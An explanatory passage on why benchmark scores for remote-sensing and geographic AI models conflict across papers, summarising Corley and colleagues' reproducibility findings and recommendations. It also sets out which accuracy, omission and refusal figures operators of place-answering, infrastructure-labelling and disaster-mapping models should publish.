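Papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model, benchmark, measure and general type of test. The scores differed by at least 5 percentage points in 47 of these cases, and by at least 10 in 18. For mapping cashew plantations, one paper gives the CROMA model a score of 30.1 and another gives it 62.2. GPT-4o scored 43.5 per cent in one paper and 88.8 in another for classifying UC Merced images without being given any examples.

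The papers often leave out details that could explain these gaps, so the gaps don't prove that anyone made a mistake. The CROMA results may come from different output stages, and the GPT-4o results from different prompts or versions of the model. Most of the scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. But some papers may have copied their numbers from earlier ones instead of repeating the test, so close agreement is not always independent confirmation.

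It is also hard to tell why one model does better than another. Of the 126 papers that name their pre-training data, 94 used a combination of datasets that no other paper used. If a model has both a new design and new data, its score doesn't show which one helped. 59 of the 152 papers released no weights, so other researchers can't run those models themselves.

Corley and colleagues make six recommendations:

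- Publish the weights under a named licence, or explain why that is impossible.
- Test on a shared core of benchmarks.
- Mark whether each comparison score was copied or measured again.
- Report how much results vary between repeated runs.
- Build one shared testing program that everyone uses.
- Test changes to the model separately from changes to its training data.

Corley and colleagues answer the objection that the field is young and will settle on common tests by itself by pointing out that benchmark use has not become more concentrated since 2023. They accept the risk that a shared core of tests would encourage developers to tune their models to it, and suggest updating the core and adding tests on new regions and dates.

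Even with a shared core, good benchmark scores would not guarantee useful maps. Corley and colleagues note that scores on small image patches may not predict the accuracy of a whole map, and that scores can be too high when test images come from places close to the training images. The published papers may not identify the best model in general, but an agency can run two candidates on the same sample of its own district and see which one misses fewer buildings there.

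### Figures an operator should publish

For a language model that answers questions about places, the main figure should be the share of wrong answers in a random sample of real user questions, with a confidence interval. A probe set can't provide this figure because its mix of questions differs from what users ask. The operator should break the result down by region, type of place and importance, and give the number of questions in each group. It should also report how often the model declines to answer. A model that declines 30 per cent of questions and gets 95 per cent of the others right answers only 66.5 per cent of all questions correctly. After each update, the operator should publish how many probe-set answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. It should also publish a separate table of the model's answers about disputed territories in each language.

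For a model that labels infrastructure, the operator should publish omission and commission errors for each class, such as bridges or substations. It should report results for critical sites separately and explain how it sampled them, without listing the sites. It should report clean accuracy alongside the success rate of each named attack and the baseline rate without that attack. It should also give the age of the reference records and the share of them confirmed by independent evidence. If it publishes a calibration figure for clear images, it should also publish one for cloudy or blurred images.

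For a disaster map, the most useful figure is the estimated number of destroyed buildings it misses. In the example, the operator would report that the map probably misses about 396 destroyed buildings, with a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 1,420, based on a random check of 500 of the 98,900 buildings marked as intact. The operator should also report the commission error, the number of buildings it could not assess and whether the checks were clustered. Separate estimates for informal settlements and isolated damage would help crews decide where to look again, though each needs a large enough sample of its own. If the operator must publish the map before anyone checks it on the ground, it should state that the omission error is unknown and give the model's results on disasters that were not in its training data.
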